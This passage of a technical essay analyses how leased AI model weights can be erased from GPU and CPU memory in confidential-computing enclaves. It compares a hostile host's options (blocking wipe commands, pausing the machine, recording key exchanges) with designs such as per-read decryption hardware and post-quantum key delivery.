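*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a newer alternative to the shared buffer, in which the processor and GPU encrypt the link between them directly. This doesn't make the weights any easier to erase after they arrive.

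Without a memory key to discard, the enclave has to overwrite the weights themselves. This needn't take long. NVIDIA lists a combined memory bandwidth of 800 petabytes per second for a data center with 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs, or 20 terabytes per second each. If eight of them shared a terabyte of weights, each would have 125 gigabytes to overwrite:

$$\frac{125\ \text{GB}}{20{,}000\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 6\ \text{milliseconds}$$

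Even at a hundredth of that speed, the job would take less than a second.

Gu and colleagues traced how the H100's driver clears memory in confidential mode. When the driver frees part of the memory, it commands a dedicated security processor on the GPU to overwrite that part. The driver signs each command, and the processor checks the signature before carrying out the command, so the host can read the commands but can't change them.

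The replies are less secure because signals that a command has finished reach the driver through shared memory without encryption or a signature. Gu and colleagues warn that the host could manipulate these signals, though they did not demonstrate an attack. In principle, a host could hold back the overwriting commands and fake the signal that they had finished. The enclave should therefore read back a sample of the memory over the encrypted channel after the wipe.

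The evidence comes mainly from the driver, since NVIDIA doesn't publish the GPU's firmware. This evidence shows which commands the driver sends, but it can't confirm that the GPU clears every byte. The owner has to trust NVIDIA for that, as it already does for attestation.

### Whether the wipe runs

An enclave whose lease has lapsed could wipe itself in this order:

1. Stop accepting requests and discard the current batch.
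2. Overwrite the data key, its expanded copies and any secret that could recover it.
3. Overwrite the weights in GPU memory and read back a sample.
4. Overwrite any weights left in CPU memory and temporary files.
5. Send the home service a signed receipt and shut down.

The enclave should erase the data key before the weights. Then, if something interrupts the wipe, the enclave can't reload the whole model from disk and has only the weights it had not yet overwritten. The programmer also needs to check that the compiler keeps the erasure code, because compilers may remove writes to variables that the program never reads again.

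All five steps need processor time, which the host controls. The four cases compare as follows:

| Case | Does the wipe code run? | Data key and CPU memory | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Yes | Overwritten | Overwritten, unless the host blocks the commands |
| Paused machine | Not until the host resumes it | Key and any weights stay, protected by the enclave | Weights stay, protected by the firewall |
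| Sudden power loss | No | Unreadable, because the processor loses its memory key | Contents fade without power |
| Hardware reset | No | Unreadable after a processor reset, unchanged after a GPU reset | NVIDIA's firmware clears it when the GPU resets |

In normal operation, the host can block the commands to the GPU. If it does, the enclave should time out after a few seconds and shut down. This destroys the key to its CPU memory and leaves the weights behind the GPU's firewall until the next reset.

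The hardest case is a host that pauses the enclave before the lease ends and never resumes it. The host can then no longer use the model, but the readable weights stay in memory for as long as the host keeps the power on. A lease can therefore limit how long a thief uses a model, but it can't guarantee that the weights are erased by a certain date.

A sudden power cut works better than a pause, even though the wipe code can't run. CPU memory then meets NIST's main conditions, because the processor encrypted the data before storing it and held the only key. In GPU memory, the weights fade because this type of memory needs constant power to keep its contents, but an H100 doesn't encrypt them as a second safeguard. The owner can't count on a power cut, though, because a host that wants the model will avoid one.

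NVIDIA expects that a host may move a GPU from one virtual machine to another, so in confidential mode the GPU must go through a reset that clears its memory before it can open a secure session with a new driver. The reset erases the weights from the GPU, but the original enclave may still be running. If it still has the data key, it can decrypt the file on disk and load the weights onto the GPU again. The program must therefore check its lease before every reload, not just at startup.

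The owner can see from the signed receipt in the last step which of its enclaves have finished. NIST's draft has a sample certificate of sanitization that, according to BitRaser, includes the device's serial number and the methods used to wipe it and verify the result. A lease receipt could include the same details for each GPU. It would show that the approved program reached the end of its wipe routine and that the memory it sampled was clear.

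The host can block the erasure receipt, and a paused enclave never sends one. To the owner, a paused machine, a machine without power and a wiped machine disconnected from the network all look the same. If no receipt arrives, the owner should assume the weights still exist.

### Decrypting the weights at each use

Enforcing the lease at each read would avoid most of these problems, because the weights would stay encrypted in memory. The difficulty is speed.

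Take a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with a trillion weights of one byte each. To produce one token, the chips have to read the whole terabyte. They can share each pass among many users, so the load depends on the number of passes per second, not the number of users. A server that gives 500 users 20 tokens a second each produces 10,000 tokens a second from 20 passes:

$$20\ \text{passes/s} \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes} = 20\ \text{TB/s}$$

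With eight GPUs, each has to decrypt 2.5 terabytes a second. A "mixture of experts" model could need less because it uses only some of its weights for each token, but requests from many users at once would probably use most of the weights anyway.

*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) describes the most detailed design for this, meant for small devices such as phones and car computers. In many of these devices, the main processor and the AI processor share one memory. On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, Naskar recovered every byte of three small models from that memory using only administrator rights.

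Tessera puts a decryption engine between the memory and the AI processor. Waiting for the data to arrive and then decrypting it would add a delay to every read. Tessera instead uses the address of each 64-byte block to compute a keystream, a string of random-looking bytes, while the memory is still fetching the block. When the encrypted block $C$ arrives, the engine combines it with the keystream to recover the weights $M$:

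$$M = C \oplus \text{keystream}(\text{key},\ \text{address})$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for a bit-by-bit comparison that takes one or two clock cycles. The readable weights go directly into the AI processor's on-chip memory, which the main processor can't read.

The method works if computing the keystream takes less time than fetching the data. Naskar measured both on three chips, using ordinary encryption software in place of the engine. On an Intel laptop processor, the keystream took 4.2 nanoseconds and the fetch 71.6. On the Xavier the figures were 16.8 and 43.2, and on the newer Jetson AGX Orin they were 12.1 and 38.7. In a simulation of 100,000 reads with varying delays, the keystream was late less than 0.1 percent of the time.

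From these measurements, Naskar projects a speed of 22.1 gigabytes a second, about 98 percent of what the memory could deliver without encryption. Nobody has built the chip. The table compares this projection with the 20 terabytes a second that the large model needs. The software rates assume that each chip computes one 64-byte keystream after another.

| Decryption rate | Gigabytes per second | Time to decrypt a terabyte once |
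|---|---|---|
| Software on the Xavier, measured | 3.8 | 4 minutes 22 seconds |
| Software on the Orin, measured | 5.3 | 3 minutes 9 seconds |
| Software on the Intel processor, measured | 15.2 | 1 minute 6 seconds |
| Tessera, projected | 22.1 | 45 seconds |
| Needed for 20 passes a second | 20,000 | 0.05 seconds |

The large model needs about 900 times Tessera's projected speed. That sounds hopeless, but Tessera's speed is limited by the memory of a small device, and a chip can have many engines. Naskar estimates that an engine for 22.4 gigabytes a second would take up 0.04 square millimeters with an older manufacturing process and use 90 milliwatts. A GPU that has to decrypt 2.5 terabytes a second would need

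$$\frac{2{,}500\ \text{GB/s}}{22.4\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 112\ \text{engines}$$

with a total area of 4.5 square millimeters and a power draw of 10 watts. To keep up with a Rubin GPU's full memory bandwidth, it would need 893 engines, 36 square millimeters and 80 watts. The Blackwell Ultra GPUs in NVIDIA's benchmark had a power limit of 1,100 watts, so even this would add only about 7 percent. The estimate leaves out the wiring and the work of fitting hundreds of engines into a GPU's memory system. Still, it suggests that the arithmetic of decryption isn't the main obstacle. The obstacle is that a chipmaker would have to design it into a new GPU.

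The design would also need changes for a terabyte model, because Naskar's address counter covers at most 256 gibibytes per model. The weights would need at least four separately numbered parts. The real limit may be lower, because the published counter gives each 64-byte block one number, but the cipher produces only 16 bytes of keystream per number. Giving each 16 bytes its own number would cut the limit to 64 gibibytes. Naskar acknowledges that Tessera doesn't detect changes to the encrypted weights, and ranks this as the most important gap to close before production.

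Tessera's most useful feature for a key lease may be that dedicated hardware erases data when the device switches tasks. The hardware overwrites the on-chip memory and clears the key from the engine, and the main processor can't prevent this. Naskar estimates that erasing 2 to 4 megabytes would take 5 to 10 microseconds.

A chipmaker could connect the same mechanism to a timer on the GPU, so that the key was erased unless a signed lease extension arrived in time. The timer would keep running while the host paused the virtual machine, and no software would have to run to erase the key. The encrypted weights could stay in GPU memory, where they would be no more useful to the host than the files on its disks. This combination would solve the paused-machine problem, but so far it is only an idea.

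### Recorded key deliveries

Even a perfect wipe can't remove what the host recorded earlier. The encrypted message that delivers the data key crosses the host's network, and the host can save it without being able to read it. If somebody later finds a way to break that encryption, the host can recover the data key from the recording and decrypt the weights on its disks, even if the enclave wiped itself years before.

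A recent announcement gives this worry a practical basis. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They name no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

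The statement doesn't mention recorded traffic, and few people can tell whether the weaknesses affect the methods enclaves use to receive keys. But the companies do recommend moving to the post-quantum standards, which replace older methods for agreeing on keys and signing messages, both of which key delivery depends on. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

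For future deliveries, the owner can encrypt the data key with an older method and a post-quantum method together, so that a thief would have to break both. This doesn't protect earlier deliveries, and neither does a new data key, because the host may have kept the old file. If the owner delivered a model's key using only an older method, it should assume the host might one day be able to read those weights. It could keep its next model off foreign machines until it can deliver keys the new way.

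The link between the processor and the GPU needs the same post-quantum protection as the home service's messages. Gu and colleagues explain that the confidential VM and the GPU negotiate their shared keys over a connection that the host can observe. A host with enough storage could record the negotiation and the whole terabyte of encrypted weights as they pass through the shared buffer. If it could later recover the keys from the recorded negotiation, it could decrypt the weights without the data key.
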